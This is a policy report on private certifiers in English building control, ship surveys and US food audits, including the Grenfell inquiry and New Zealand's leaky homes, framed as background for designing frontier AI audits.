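# What happened when private certifiers took over government inspection in building, shipping and food, and what it suggests for frontier AI audits

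## What changes when a private certifier does a government inspector's job?

In private certification, a body outside government checks whether a building, a ship or a food producer meets a standard, and other people rely on its approval. England let private firms compete with council building inspectors under the Building Act 1984. Most maritime countries leave much of the surveying of their ships to private societies, and American food buyers ask for private audits of plants that federal inspectors seldom visit. In most of these arrangements, the inspected party chooses its own certifier (client choice) and pays the fee, so the certifier is client-paid. The same design question now arises for artificial intelligence. In 2026 US states began to legislate for frontier AI audits, which are outside assessments of whether the developers of the most capable models keep their safety commitments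 or obey the law.

A council inspector approved the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, the west London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017, though many people think of the fire as a failure of private inspection. According to Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell 'reviewing 130 projects'*, the public inquiry heard that the inspector, John Hoban of the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, had 130 projects at once, including complex jobs of a kind he had never handled. Private certifiers are usually compared with public inspectors, and at Grenfell public inspection failed, although the inquiry also found that competition for clients had distorted building control in both councils and private firms.

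### What an inspector does, and what governments gave away

An inspector examines something, judges it against a standard, approves or refuses it, and enforces the decision if the owner resists. English building inspectors do all four. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up on the inquiry's recommendation, lists their tasks as assessing plans and notices against the Building Regulations, visiting the site, identifying breaches and securing compliance, and issuing a final certificate. The certificate means only that the inspector took reasonable steps to check that the work complied, which is less than a house buyer might suppose. It does not guarantee the workmanship, and the inspector is not expected to find every defect.

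Governments readily let private certifiers examine and judge the work, and in many cases approve it, but kept almost all enforcement for themselves. In England, a private building control firm (an approved inspector under the 1984 Act, now a registered building control approver) sends the council an initial notice and then handles building control through to the final certificate. If the builder refuses to fix a fault, the firm cannot order him to comply or to stop. Only the council's building control department can serve those notices, so the firm has to hand the job back, which is called reversion. The panel heard that some firms may put this off to avoid harming a commercial relationship. Councils also kept responsibility for prosecutions, dangerous structures and demolitions, and for what Sir George Young, then a junior minister, called the "linked powers" (Hansard, 1983). These are controls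 outside the building regulations that take effect when somebody deposits plans for approval.

Writing the standard and licensing the certifier are two more powers that a list of an inspector's tasks leaves out. In shipping, private bodies write much of the standard. A classification society sets technical rules for ships and surveys ships against them. Under the *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013) of the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, a government's own safety certificate may rest partly on the society's structural, mechanical and electrical requirements. In England, ministers kept control of the building rules but were willing to share the licensing. The 1983 bill allowed either the minister or a body he designated to approve inspectors, and John Fraser, speaking for the Labour opposition, objected that "the buck ought to stop with the Minister" (Hansard, 1983). The National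 House Building Council was the only approved inspector from 1986 until an industry register opened in 1997. Licensing has since returned to the state, through the Building Safety Regulator that Parliament created in 2022.

### Replacement, delegation and addition

In a replacement arrangement, private approval replaces public approval, and no public inspector looks at the work unless something goes wrong. An English building job works this way when the client chooses a private firm. Clients can also choose the council, so England as a whole has a mixed system, with close to 250 council departments and around 80 private firms by the panel's count. The 2022 reforms ended that choice for higher-risk buildings, where the Building Safety Regulator handles building control itself.

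In shipping, private bodies inspect ships in the state's name. A ship's flag state, the country whose flag it flies, must ensure that the ship meets the international conventions. Those conventions assign surveys to the flag state's own officers but allow it to entrust them to organisations it recognises, according to IMO's *Recognized Organizations*. A recognised organisation is nearly always a classification society. By September 2012, 112 of IMO's 170 member states had delegated authority in this way, according to *A study on the oversight scheme over recognized organizations* (Park, 2012). The flag state remains responsible for the surveys it delegates. The safety-of-life-at-sea convention, as reproduced in acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951 (Act No. 57 of 1951)*, says the flag administration "shall fully guarantee the completeness and efficiency" of the survey in every case.

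The societies work for both shipowners and flag states. Deutsche Flagge's *Classification societies*, a page of the German flag administration, distinguishes checking a ship against the societies' own class rules, which they do for the shipowner, from statutory work, which they do for flag states. IACS, the societies' trade association, describes the same double role in *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022). So one firm may survey a hull both for the owner, who wants to insure or sell the ship, and for the government that is supposed to police the owner.

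In food, private audits mostly supplement thin public inspection, and no legal power changes hands. In a third-party food audit, a private auditor checks a farm or plant, usually because a buyer such as a supermarket or restaurant chain demands it, and the supplier usually pays. Amanda Hitt of the Government Accountability Project, a watchdog group, told Michael Garry, who reported on the system in early 2012, that people mistake these audits for the equivalent of a federal inspection. The Food Safety Modernization Act, then a year old, came closer to delegation by expanding the part that private auditors could play in authorising some imported foods, but it did not regulate the auditors themselves.

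On the six points that matter most for later comparison, the sectors line up like this:

| | Building control in England | Ship surveys | US food audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the certifier? | The client, except for higher-risk buildings | The shipowner, among societies the flag state recognises | The producer, within what its buyer will accept |
| Who pays? | The client | The shipowner | Usually the producer |
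| Who licenses it? | The Building Safety Regulator | The flag state, under IMO's code | No public licence for most domestic audits in 2012 |
| Who can enforce? | Councils, and the regulator for higher-risk buildings | The flag state, and the port state by detaining the ship | Government by law, the buyer by refusing the goods |
| Who re-inspects? | Nobody as routine; the council takes over after a reversion | The flag state by supplementary survey, and port state control | Government inspectors, infrequently |
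| Who is liable? | Client, designer and contractor for compliance | The flag state to other states under the convention, the owner for the ship | The producer; auditors declined to insure their audits |

Under port state control, shown in the third column, a country inspects foreign ships that enter its ports and can detain them.

No rule in any of the three sectors forbids certifiers to take payment from the clients they certify. IMO's code forbids a recognised organisation to be the designer, builder, owner or user of what it certifies, or to depend substantially on a single commercial enterprise for its revenue. But the code also refers to the organisation's "clients" and "potential customers". A classification society with several hundred shipowners as clients satisfies the revenue rule, yet any of them can still engage in certifier shopping, which means switching, or threatening to switch,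 to a more lenient certifier. The experiments address how much that threat affects certifiers' reports.

In the English debate on independence in December 1983, Fraser moved a clause to bar approved inspectors from any financial or professional interest in the work they supervised (Hansard, 1983). Teddy Taylor, a Conservative who called the bill splendid, nonetheless feared "a cosy relationship" between builders, surveyors and inspectors. Ian Gow, the housing minister, agreed with the principle but wanted exceptions for minor works, and he left the detail to regulations so that ministers could tighten the definition later. The clause concerned a stake in the building work, not the fee a builder pays for inspection.

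Client choice may not last in England, as the panel would end it in the long run. In the UK government's initial response, *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), ministers accepted the panel's diagnosis and committed to analysing its recommendations further.

### Why governments did it

The usual reasons given for private certification are scarce staff, speed, expertise and choice. Their importance varied by sector, and in England scarce staff became a reason only after the change. In Hansard's *Housing and Building Control Bill*, Gow opened the July 1983 debate by calling the existing system cumbersome and bureaucratic. He said that critics found the regulations inflexible and costly, and he attacked the councils' monopoly. He argued that people should have more freedom and choice, and accept the responsibility that went with them. Using a private inspector would be optional.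 He did not base his case on a shortage of public inspectors, and in December a Labour member, Peter Hardy, told the House that the Rotherham area alone had 21 building control officers, 19 of them qualified. Gerald Kaufman, replying for the opposition in July, thought the reform would produce more officialdom because councils would end up inspecting the private inspections.

Many clients turned to private firms for quicker and more flexible service, according to the Building Control Independent Panel. The staff shortage came later. The regulator's data now suggest that England is about 2,000 inspectors short, with another 1,500 expected to retire by 2035. Private firms have filled some of the gap but probably widened it too, because they pay more than councils can and hire away inspectors whom councils have just trained.

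Flag states do seem to have delegated surveys mainly because they lacked staff and expertise. According to a training presentation from TRACECA, a transport programme for the corridor between Europe and Asia, virtually all administrations find it necessary to delegate at least some survey work. Ships need surveys wherever they are, and few governments keep naval architects in foreign ports. Park attributes weak enforcement of the shipping conventions largely to states' lack of initiative, capable staff and money. Yet IMO expects those same states to supervise their recognised organisations with people who know both the national rules and the classification society's. A government that delegates because it has no surveyors will find this hard.

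American food audits came less from government decisions than from buyers who wanted them. Hitt objected to the idea that public bodies might come to rely on them. In her view, even a federal inspection once every five years is a "threat" to a company that cuts corners, while an audit is only as strict as the company or its customer wants.

### How anyone could tell whether it worked

The best-known evidence on private certifiers comes from disasters. In late July 2011 an auditor gave the cantaloupe packing shed at Jensen Farms in Colorado 96 points out of 100. Within days a listeria outbreak began, which the Food and Drug Administration tied to conditions in the shed. By the following February, Garry reported, nearly 150 people had fallen ill and 32 of them had died. An Iowa egg farm and the Peanut Corporation of America had also held "superior" ratings before salmonella outbreaks.

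These cases are strong evidence against the particular audits but much weaker evidence against auditing in general, because inquiries begin with a failure and nobody investigates a plant that passed its audit and made no one ill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 of 1,000 plants pass their audit and ten outbreaks follow. If the audit is worthless, nine or ten of the outbreaks will come from plants that passed. Now suppose the audit is good, so that a plant that failed is ten times as likely to cause an outbreak as a plant that passed. The 50 failures then count as much as 500 passes, so plants that passed will still cause 950/1,450 of the ten outbreaks, or between six and seven. Telling the two audits apart requires the outbreak rates among plants that passed and plants that failed, and an inquiry provides neither. But an inquiry can usefully show how an audit failed, by identifying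 what the auditor did not open or ask about.

Comparing defect counts would avoid the wait for a catastrophe, but a careful inspector finds more faults than a lazy one, so a short list may mean either a sound building or a quick visit. Faults found later are better evidence, though they can take years to appear, and most originate with the designer or builder rather than the inspector. In England, the records are not good enough for the comparison anyway. The panel found that current datasets do not reliably capture inspections, outcomes or enforcement action.

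Ship detentions are public, numerous and made by officials whom the shipowner did not hire. But a detention is primarily a finding about the ship, so port authorities need a rule for when it also counts against the classification society that certified the ship. Asia-Pacific port states use the Tokyo MOU's *Criteria for attribution of RO responsibility*. Under these criteria, a detention can count against the society only if the fault falls under a certificate that the society issued or endorsed and the society also made the last survey. If a government surveyor made the last survey, the society is not held responsible, even if its own earlier survey missed the fault. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but the resulting figures will understate how often societies miss faults.

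The best available measure is the backcheck, a repeat inspection by someone independent to test the first inspector's report. A disagreement between the two doesn't necessarily mean the first inspector was wrong, because conditions change between visits. Auditors use this to defend themselves. Craig Wilson, then head of food safety at the retailer Costco, complained to Garry that after a failure they would say everything had been fine while they were there. The second inspector may also be applying a stricter standard, since most food audits, as the industry writer Jim Prevor noted, test for standard practice in the trade rather than best practice. A backcheck is most informative when it comes soon after the first visit, uses the same standard and covers jobs drawn at random, but few backchecks meet all three conditions.

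All of this evidence lacks a good comparison group. To show that private certifiers do worse than public inspectors, we would want both to inspect the same work, or work assigned to them at random. But clients choose who inspects their work. A developer in a hurry may go to a private firm and a cautious one to the council, in which case the buildings would differ before any inspector arrived. Troubled jobs also revert from private firms to councils, so a simple count of bad outcomes could make private firms look better than they are. Councils are an imperfect control too, because they have competed for the same clients for decades under some of the same pressures. If councils had kept re-inspecting the private firms' work, as Kaufman scornfully predicted, England would now have about forty years of backchecks.

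## What did private competition do to building control in England?

Ian Gow, who attacked the councils' monopoly on building control, promised the Commons competition in 1983, but it took more than a decade to arrive. Until 1997 the only private inspector a client could hire was the National House Building Council (NHBC), which also sells warranties on new homes. The industry soon objected to NHBC's monopoly on private inspection. According to the Building Control Independent Panel, the government then decided that one independent body should approve inspectors, and other firms entered once the Construction Industry Council's register opened.

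Private firms grew from then on, while tighter budgets made it hard for many councils to maintain their building control departments. Some areas kept strong public teams, but others came to rely heavily on private firms.

In 2012 and 2013, ministers loosened the system further by removing several of the key stages at which builders had to notify the council. These notices give inspectors a chance to check foundations or drains before later work covers them. With fewer compulsory stages, clients could bargain over the number of visits. The panel says only that the change "arguably" made inspection more discretionary. It heard of standard houses and extensions that nobody inspected until completion, so structural defects went unnoticed, and of small commercial fit-outs with no meaningful oversight. It doesn't say how common these cases were, or whether councils or private firms were responsible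 for them.

Over the same years, more and more jobs left building control altogether because government schemes let registered tradespeople certify their own work. These schemes began with gas and electrical work, where a regulator licenses and reassesses installers, and the panel thinks that arrangement works. The panel is much more critical of later additions such as insulation, where it links poor work to serious illness and deaths.

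Under the Building Safety Act 2022, every building control professional, public or private, now has to register with the Building Safety Regulator. Inspectors told the panel that the system for renewing registration was rigid and relied too much on exams. The panel fears that experienced people will leave rather than renew.

### Taking on a job and handing it back

At the time of the Grenfell refurbishment, a client who used the council for work on a block of flats had to deposit full plans. The council had five weeks, or up to two months by agreement, to pass or reject them, and could reject them only if they were defective or showed a breach of the regulations. A private firm's job starts with an initial notice, which needs much less detail about the design. Some smaller council jobs can also start with a notice, but the panel believes that the different rules encourage "route shopping",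 in which clients look for the route that involves the least scrutiny before work begins.

Councils and private firms also set their prices under different rules. Regulations from 2010 restrict what councils can recover in fees, and councils cannot charge for some statutory work, such as investigating complaints and taking enforcement action. Private firms can charge what they like, including, in the view of the Building Control Independent Panel, too little to pay for proper oversight. The panel wrote in its initial problem statement (2025) that developers in a hurry would often choose the lowest quote that offered the quickest sign-off, and it promised to test whether this still happened. Its final report records concern that client pressure decides how much inspection a job gets, but contains no figures on fees or on visits per job.

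A council may gain little even when it wins the work. The panel heard that fee income is often absorbed into the council's general budget, while a private firm can spend its fees on more inspectors.

Some firms reportedly put off reverting a job to the council to keep a client happy, but councils also told the panel that firms handed work back in unreasonable circumstances. The same firm may well do both, since it has reason to keep a job while it is profitable and to give it up once it becomes expensive. The council then becomes responsible for a half-finished building whose early stages it never saw.

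Councils also inherit jobs when a firm fails. The panel saw "some evidence" that firms had taken on work too cheaply and inspected it too little, and it blames this for the closure of businesses such as the Assent Group. It says the closures left councils with sudden extra work and no quick way to hire people to do it. A price war could plausibly end this way, but the panel published no accounts for Assent and no count of the projects that councils had to take over.

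### The council inspector at Grenfell Tower

The most detailed record of an English building control failure concerns a council, Kensington and Chelsea. Its building control department dealt with the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower from June 2012, when the architects, Studio E, asked for initial advice, until 7 July 2016, when it issued a completion certificate. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) examined the department's work in volume 4 of its Phase 2 report. The council accepted that it should not have issued the certificate.

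John Allen, who managed the department's special projects, handled Grenfell Tower first. In September 2013 the council restructured the department, cut its staff substantially and made Allen its manager. From then on, each surveyor took whatever work came in from his own area, however large or complicated. John Hoban, the surveyor with 130 projects, took over the tower late that year. He had been a building control officer at the council for more than 25 years. He had never dealt with the overcladding of a residential tower, and Allen did not know that.

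Official guidance offered two main ways to show that a tall building's outer wall was safe. The designer could use insulation of limited combustibility, along with other precautions, or put the whole wall system through a full-scale fire test under British Standard 8414. Hoban accepted the manufacturer's claim that Celotex RS5000, the main insulation, had passed such a test. A pass applies only to the combination of panel, insulation and fixings tested, but he neither asked for the test report nor checked that the wall at Grenfell matched the one in the test.

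The inquiry considered two of his errors the most serious. He did not recognise that the polyethylene cores of the cladding panels made them highly combustible, and he did not recognise that the insulation, which he could see on his visits, was not of limited combustibility. He also had a specification that showed Styrofoam in the window panels, but had not read it properly. He never checked on site whether the windows were surrounded by cavity barriers, which are meant to slow the spread of fire inside the wall. He made no visits between 15 May and 17 August 2015, although contractors were installing the cladding then.

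Hoban lacked some of the knowledge the job required. He had not read the main industry guidance on the fire performance of cladding, and he did not think himself competent to judge test data, which he left to fire engineers. Allen and the inquiry's expert, Beryl Menzies, both thought a building control officer should be able to read such data critically. Hoban's only formal training was the department's lunchtime seminars, which ran four to six times in most years and were sometimes given by manufacturers.

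He also trusted the other people on the project. He had worked with Studio E and Exova, the fire engineers, on another scheme. The inquiry thought it quite likely that someone from Harley, the cladding contractor, had told him, correctly, that similar materials had been used on other towers. He assumed that these professionals had checked the materials themselves, and the inquiry concluded that he was "lulled into a false sense of security".

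Hoban and Allen disagreed about how far overwork explained all this. Hoban said the pressure had affected his work and that he had asked for help in 2015 without result. Allen denied that the workload had grown substantially after the restructuring, but after giving evidence he disclosed notes showing that he had known between May 2014 and October 2015 that Hoban was struggling to carry out site visits. The inquiry held Hoban primarily responsible but found that an excessive workload and poor management had hampered him.

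The whole department shared at least one failing. Before certifying the work, a council had to take all reasonable steps to establish that the contractor had given fire safety information to whoever would run the building. Officers in Kensington only asked the contractor whether he had done so. The inquiry suspected that other councils did much the same.

Ignorance, misplaced trust, overwork and weak management could cause such errors in a department with no competitors. The council also had a conflict of interest that did not depend on competition, since it was inspecting public-sector work on public housing. The panel notes this conflict and worries that a weak building control service may miss the chance to challenge its own authority, or that the authority may ignore its advice. Giving all the work to councils would leave this conflict in place and probably extend it to projects for which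 councils now use outside inspectors.

### What the inquiry blamed on competition

The Grenfell inquiry did blame competition for a wider fault in building control. The inquiry, as quoted in the panel's 2025 problem statement, found that many clients, contractors and architects saw building control mainly as a source of advice and assistance. Building control bodies encouraged this view, preferring to help applicants get approval rather than enforce the regulations rigorously. The inquiry named "the introduction into the system of commercial interests" as one cause. It found that approved inspectors wanted to win and keep clients, which was at odds with their duty to protect the public, and that competition for work had then given council departments "a similar conflict of interest".

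The point about councils matters more for policy than the one about private firms, because it affects whether giving the work back to councils would fix the problem. If inspectors are lenient because clients can go elsewhere, a council that needs the fees will be tempted to be lenient too, and a change of ownership alone won't help.

The inquiry's recommendations, reproduced in the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), asked for an independent panel to consider whether people with a commercial interest should perform building control at all, and whether a national authority should take over all of it. Ministers accepted both in full. They appointed Judith Hackitt, the engineer who had led the review of building regulations after the fire, and four others, including a former housing minister, Nick Raynsford, and a former director of regulation at the Health and Safety Executive.

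Hackitt's panel met monthly from April 2025 to March 2026. It held a four-week call for evidence, visited inspectors in several regions, and spoke to NHBC, the industry's professional bodies, and Grenfell United, which represents survivors and bereaved families. Its evidence consists mostly of what these people told it. They were well placed to know how the system works, but many also had an interest in how it would change. The panel also set out its view early, in a problem statement it wrote after three meetings and before the call for evidence. It said there that if people largely agreed with the statement, it would rather concentrate on solutions than discuss the problems further.

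It could not have learned much more from official data. The panel's final report puts the number of council building control authorities at approximately 300 in its summary and close to 250 in a later chapter. The Building Safety Regulator collects performance indicators from councils and firms, but inspectors described them as costly and too numerous, and many measure process rather than results. The panel wants no more than 20, covering matters such as whether inspection was sufficient and whether the work complied. Nobody has yet published figures of this kind that would let a reader compare a council with a private firm.

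### Was competition the cause?

The panel argues that client choice drives fees below the cost of doing the job properly, low fees reduce the number and depth of visits, and neglected projects come back to the council late. The evidence is weaker for the later steps. Private firms are free to undercut, and inspectors from both sectors say that clients press for light inspection. It is much harder to say whether the buildings are worse as a result, because no dataset compares defects by type of inspector.

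The government has not measured the results of inspection even for drains. In October 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP Lisa Smart asked how well building control secured compliance with the rules on drainage connections. The minister, Florence Eshalomi, replied that her department had made no specific assessment, although officials were taking steps towards one (UK Parliament, *Sewers*, 2026).

Underfunding is the main rival explanation. Council budgets shrank in the same years in which private firms expanded and ministers removed the notification points, so we cannot separate the effects of the three from their timing alone. It is also unclear whether the growth of private firms was a cause or a result of the councils' weakness. The panel says that private firms expanded to fill gaps left by weak councils, but also that they weakened councils by undercutting their prices and attracting their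 staff. Both can be true, but a minister who accepted only the first explanation would give councils more money and still let developers choose their inspector.

Combustible cladding turned up across the United Kingdom, so Kensington's inspector was far from the only one to miss it. Misleading test claims and an industry that accepted them too readily would explain this pattern, but so would a market in which every inspector, public or private, had reason not to be strict. The cladding therefore does not settle whether competition weakened inspection.

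A better test would backcheck a random sample of similar jobs, such as extensions of the same size in the same town, and count each reverted job against the firm that began it. It would also separate councils that compete hard for fees from those that don't. If the competitive councils performed like the private firms and the other councils did better, the likely cause of poor checking would be builders' freedom to choose their inspector. If all councils with enough staff did well, however hard they competed, the likely cause would be a lack of money.

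Without such a study, the case against client choice rests mainly on incentives and testimony. That may be enough to justify a change, since the public gains little from letting builders choose their own regulator, but it doesn't show how many defects the change would prevent.

### The defence of private firms, and the warranty argument

Private firms can reasonably reply that the system could not run without them. England is already short of inspectors, and if councils had to do all the work, it would fall to the departments least able to recruit. The panel found skilled and committed inspectors in both sectors and concluded that the mixed system "can and should remain".

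It even wants to let private firms serve compliance and stop notices themselves, while leaving prosecution to public bodies. At present, a firm has to hand a job over to a public body before anyone can act, and it loses the rest of its fee, which gives it a reason to delay. The new powers would remove that reason, but a firm might still avoid serving a notice for fear of losing the client's next project. The powers would therefore probably do more good if clients no longer chose the firm.

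A different defence is that NHBC provides warranties as well as inspections, and a firm that will have to pay for defects has a reason to find them while they are still cheap to fix. The panel accepts this in principle, provided that the inspection stays independent and the charges are transparent. The argument also applies to the public sector, because the other main provider of combined warranties and building control is LABC, the councils' building control body.

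The strength of the incentive depends on which defects lead to a claim. For illustration, a visit that costs the firm £150 and cuts the chance of a £20,000 claim by one percentage point saves it £200 on average, so the visit is worth making. If half of these defects come to light only after the cover has expired, the saving drops to £100 and the firm loses money on the visit, although the visit is worth just as much to the owner. Some breaches may never produce a claim, such as a doorway too narrow for a wheelchair, or combustible material in a wall that never catches fire, so a warranty gives the firm more reason to check foundations than fire safety.

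Critics told the panel that combining warranties with building control can also weaken inspection. The warranty fee may subsidise building control, which lets a provider win the inspection job on price. When one visit serves both purposes, nobody is there to challenge the inspector's view. The panel could not say how often this happened and asked the department to look into it. According to Mondaq's *Government Responds To Single Construction Regulator Consultation*, ministers are considering whether to bring into force powers that would require every new home to carry an insurer-backed warranty meeting minimum standards. Tighter standards would strengthen the incentive to inspect well only to the extent that they made the provider pay for more.

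### Ending choice but keeping the firms

The panel proposed keeping private provision but ending clients' choice of inspector. Councils' statutory duties would pass to fewer, larger public authorities called Building Control Bodies, which would be independent of councils. Every project outside the higher-risk regime, including the public sector's own, would go to one of these bodies. The body would make the early checks, assign an inspector according to competence, capacity and risk, and issue the completion certificate.

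Private firms would still visit sites and deal with builders. The panel considered letting the new bodies also do that work, with internal barriers to stop them favouring their own staff, but preferred to confine them to statutory functions. Councils could keep offering inspections in competition with the firms, possibly through joint companies like those some already run.

Builders would probably still pay for inspection. The panel suggests set fees, which clients would pay through a digital system, and it wants the income ringfenced from any larger budget. Because the client would pay the inspector but not choose him, he could not win a job by quoting less or lose the next one by being strict, at least once the scheme was fully in place.

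For a transitional period, clients could state a preference, and the Building Control Body would have the final say. If it granted nearly every request, builders would still be choosing their own inspectors. The panel thinks the regulator's existing data could be used to automate most of these decisions, which is surprising given how unreliable it found the current data. An automatic system could check that an inspector was registered for the type of building, but it would have little basis for judging the quality of the inspector's work.

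Some of the panel's proposals could go ahead without any of this. The panel asked ministers to consider minimum inspections for standard types of building, at stages such as foundations, drainage, structural work and completion, with fees that cover the visits. Firms and councils could then no longer undercut each other by skipping those stages. This would address much of the complaint about price competition while leaving client choice in place, and it would be easier to reverse. An inspector could still make every required visit and overlook the problems he found.

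The panel warned against moving too fast, citing the creation of the Building Safety Regulator as a lesson in pacing change to what the system can absorb. It had also heard that the demands of higher-risk buildings were putting growing pressure on the regulator's oversight of everyone else. Allocation would need legislation and take several years, while the country is also trying to build 1.5 million homes.

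### The government's response

Ministers published their initial response on 20 May 2026, the same day as the panel's report. They accepted its five principles, including that regulatory decisions must be insulated from commercial incentives in both sectors, but did not commit to ending client choice. *Building Control Independent Panel* (2026), on the website of the private inspection firm SOCOTEC Building Control, sets out the response, including a promise to consult on the recommendations where necessary.

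The immediate measures deal mostly with capacity. The government is putting £55 million over three years into the workforce, including £5 million to try out new ways of working together in a few areas with a lot of housebuilding and too few inspectors. It intends to let councils recover the full cost of more of their work, and it promised a plan for replacing paper records. These measures address the underfunding explanation more directly than the competition explanation. LABC (2026) welcomed the report and the money but did not say whether it supported ending client choice.

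In July 2026 the government again said, in its plans for a single construction regulator, that it agreed with the panel's principles. The panel's scheme relies on that regulator for national oversight, but Mondaq reports that ministers do not expect to start setting it up before 2028. On 20 October, Eshalomi told Parliament that a full response to the panel's recommendations would come "in due course".

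The UK government's September progress report already lists both of the inquiry's recommendations on building control as complete, because the inquiry asked only for a panel to consider the questions and the panel had done so. Outside the higher-risk regime, builders in England can still choose who inspects their work.

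## Did private building certifiers do better in other countries?

Private certifiers performed poorly in New Zealand and Australia, but so did the public bodies that worked alongside them or were supposed to supervise them. Both countries also introduced private competition around the time they made their building rules more flexible, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from letting clients choose their inspector. The Netherlands and Turkey may eventually provide better tests. Dutch clients began hiring private inspectors for simple buildings in January 2024, while Turkey has required private inspection since 2001 but stopped letting clients choose their inspector in 2019.

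### New Zealand's new code and new certifiers

New Zealand's reform began with the building industry's complaints about cost. In 1986 the government set up a commission, which found 19 departments administering building provisions under more than 30 Acts, according to Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*. Councils added their own bylaws. The Building Act 1991 replaced most of this with one national code, in force from January 1993. The code was performance-based, meaning it set out what a building had to achieve and let the owner choose materials and methods. The economist Layton notes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the Act also aimed to improve inspectors' service by letting private certifiers compete with councils.

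An owner could hire a certifier, instead of relying on the council, to check the technical side of an application. If the plans met the code, the certifier issued a certificate, and the council granted consent based on it. The certifier could then inspect the site and certify the finished work. The Building Industry Authority, the national regulator, approved each certifier for a defined scope of work, and the council handled anything outside it. Hunn's group asked the authority to clarify this split responsibility. Councils remained responsible for enforcement, as in England.

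The certifiers started work some time after the code took effect. The trade magazine Building Today reports that insurance difficulties delayed the first two, in Dunedin and Mount Maunganui, for three years before the authority approved them. Councils therefore probably inspected everything built in the code's first year or two.

From the mid-1990s, many New Zealand buyers wanted Mediterranean-style houses with balconies enclosed in cladding, a continuous outer skin of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene, and no eaves. The country is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its wind drives rain into cracks and joints. Layton explains that these houses commonly had no drainage cavity behind the cladding, so water that got in could not get out. From 1995, builders also often framed them with untreated timber, which rots more easily.

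In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 had such problems. Its consensus forecast was 42,000 homes and NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, covering repairs, legal costs and other costs. An expert panel that included homeowners' representatives preferred 89,000 homes and almost $23 billion, according to Building Today's *Weathertightness*. The panel expected at least 80 per cent of homes with monolithic cladding, the continuous skin described above, to fail within 15 years. Officials thought the panel's total was probably too high.

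The $11.3 billion is not the cost of private certification, or even of the 1991 reform. Layton points out that residential building prices roughly doubled between 1991 and 2008, so the bill is about $5.6 billion in 1991 prices, and less if discounted for the years before owners had to pay. A full calculation would also exclude leaks that would have happened under the old rules and subtract whatever owners gained from cheaper, more inventive construction. Layton thought it just conceivable that the reform had produced a net benefit.

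### Who had approved the leaking homes?

The Building Industry Authority appointed Don Hunn, a former State Services Commissioner, and two colleagues in February 2002 and asked them, among other things, whether the authority had done its job properly. They visited leaking buildings and interviewed owners, builders, council inspectors and private certifiers in confidence.

Hunn and colleagues criticised councils and private certifiers for much the same failings. The law required both to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that a building complied with the code. But the authority's guidance set no measurable criteria for durability and damp, so inspectors had to use their own judgement. They relied heavily on product appraisals from BRANZ, the building research association, and on "producer statements", in which a designer or contractor vouches for the work. In many cases both councils and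 certifiers accepted these without further scrutiny, much as the council inspector at Grenfell accepted the insulation manufacturer's claims. The group also thought both inspected too little to meet the legal test.

The group thought the authority's reviews of councils and certifiers were adequate but not rigorous enough. The authority was understaffed and took a low-key view of its role, and no minister appears to have questioned this.

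Comparing types of builder suggests that design and site practice mattered a good deal. Most large housing companies built more than 100 houses a year, and those that kept to proven designs generally avoided the leaks that Hunn and colleagues saw in one-off speculative houses and developers' apartment blocks. All these builders worked under the same code and had inspectors from the same councils and private firms. On a large apartment site, more than 50 subcontractors might work for a main contractor who hardly knew them. However, the comparison rests on Hunn and colleagues' general impression, and it would be misleading if apartment developers hired private certifiers much more often than the housing companies did.

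An evaluation of the government's repair scheme by MBIE, the ministry responsible for building, reported 6,945 claims for 10,303 dwellings by February 2013. Most of these dwellings were built or altered between 1993 and 2003, and for most of that period both councils and private certifiers were inspecting homes. The evaluation's claims tables sort cases by status, method of resolution and age of house, but not by who had inspected the house, so they don't show how many of the failed homes councils had approved.

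Officials must have known who had inspected at least some of the houses, because they needed this to decide whether a council had to help pay for repairs. Under the 2011 repair scheme, taxpayers covered a quarter of the approved repair cost and participating councils another quarter. According to the New Zealand Gazette's *Financial Assistance Criteria*, a council did not have to contribute if it had neither inspected the house nor issued its compliance certificate.

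As with the food audits, a count of failures would mean little without the number of homes that councils and private certifiers each inspected. The comparison would also need separate figures for apartments and ordinary houses. The riskiest designs became popular only after the code's first years, so homes from those years, before private certifiers arrived, may not show how well councils did without competition.

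The number of claims also understates the problem, because owners had to claim within ten years of the building work. The average age of a home at the time of its claim rose from 5.5 years in the 2003 financial year to 9.5 years in 2013, so by then many owners were close to the limit.

### New Zealand gives inspection back to councils

Some private certifiers had already closed after insurers added exclusions to their policies when, in September 2004, ministers refused interim arrangements that would have let the rest continue. John Pfahlert, who ran the Building Industry Federation, said that many communities depended entirely on private certifiers and that their councils had too few inspectors to take over (Scoop, *Uncertainty and chaos outcome of govt decision*, 2004). He was lobbying against the decision and gave no figures, but the warning was plausible because councils cannot hire experienced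 inspectors quickly.

The Building Act 2004 required councils to pass an outside assessment of their staff, equipment and procedures before they could approve building work. It still let private organisations apply too, if they had arrangements to protect consumers. When Layton wrote, 69 councils had registered, but no private organisations had.

A fall in leaks after 2004 would not prove that councils were better inspectors than private certifiers. By then councils had to meet standards that had not applied to them before, and the Building Industry Authority had already decided to stop endorsing sealed cladding without a drainage cavity in high-risk areas. Better rules and better-run councils could each have reduced failures even if private certifiers had stayed.

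Returning inspection to councils also did not settle who was responsible for a sound building. A 2009 government review found that many designers thought it was the builder's job to meet the code, while many builders thought it was the council's. In Auckland, councils carry out about 160,000 inspections a year, and between 14 and 37 per cent fail the first time, depending on the stage of the work, according to interest.co.nz. These failures show that inspectors now find many faults, but they may also mean that builders still rely on inspectors to find faults that the builders should have caught themselves.

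### Australia let private surveyors handle the whole job

Australia's states and territories opened building approval to private surveyors during the 1990s, mostly following a Model Building Act drawn up in 1991. An owner could hire one surveyor for everything from checking the plans to issuing the certificate that allowed people to move in. To protect councils from liability, the model limited their role to keeping the documents. Four of the eight jurisdictions adopted this version, including the three with the most construction. The other four used variations in which a public authority could accept the private surveyor's certificate without making its own judgment.

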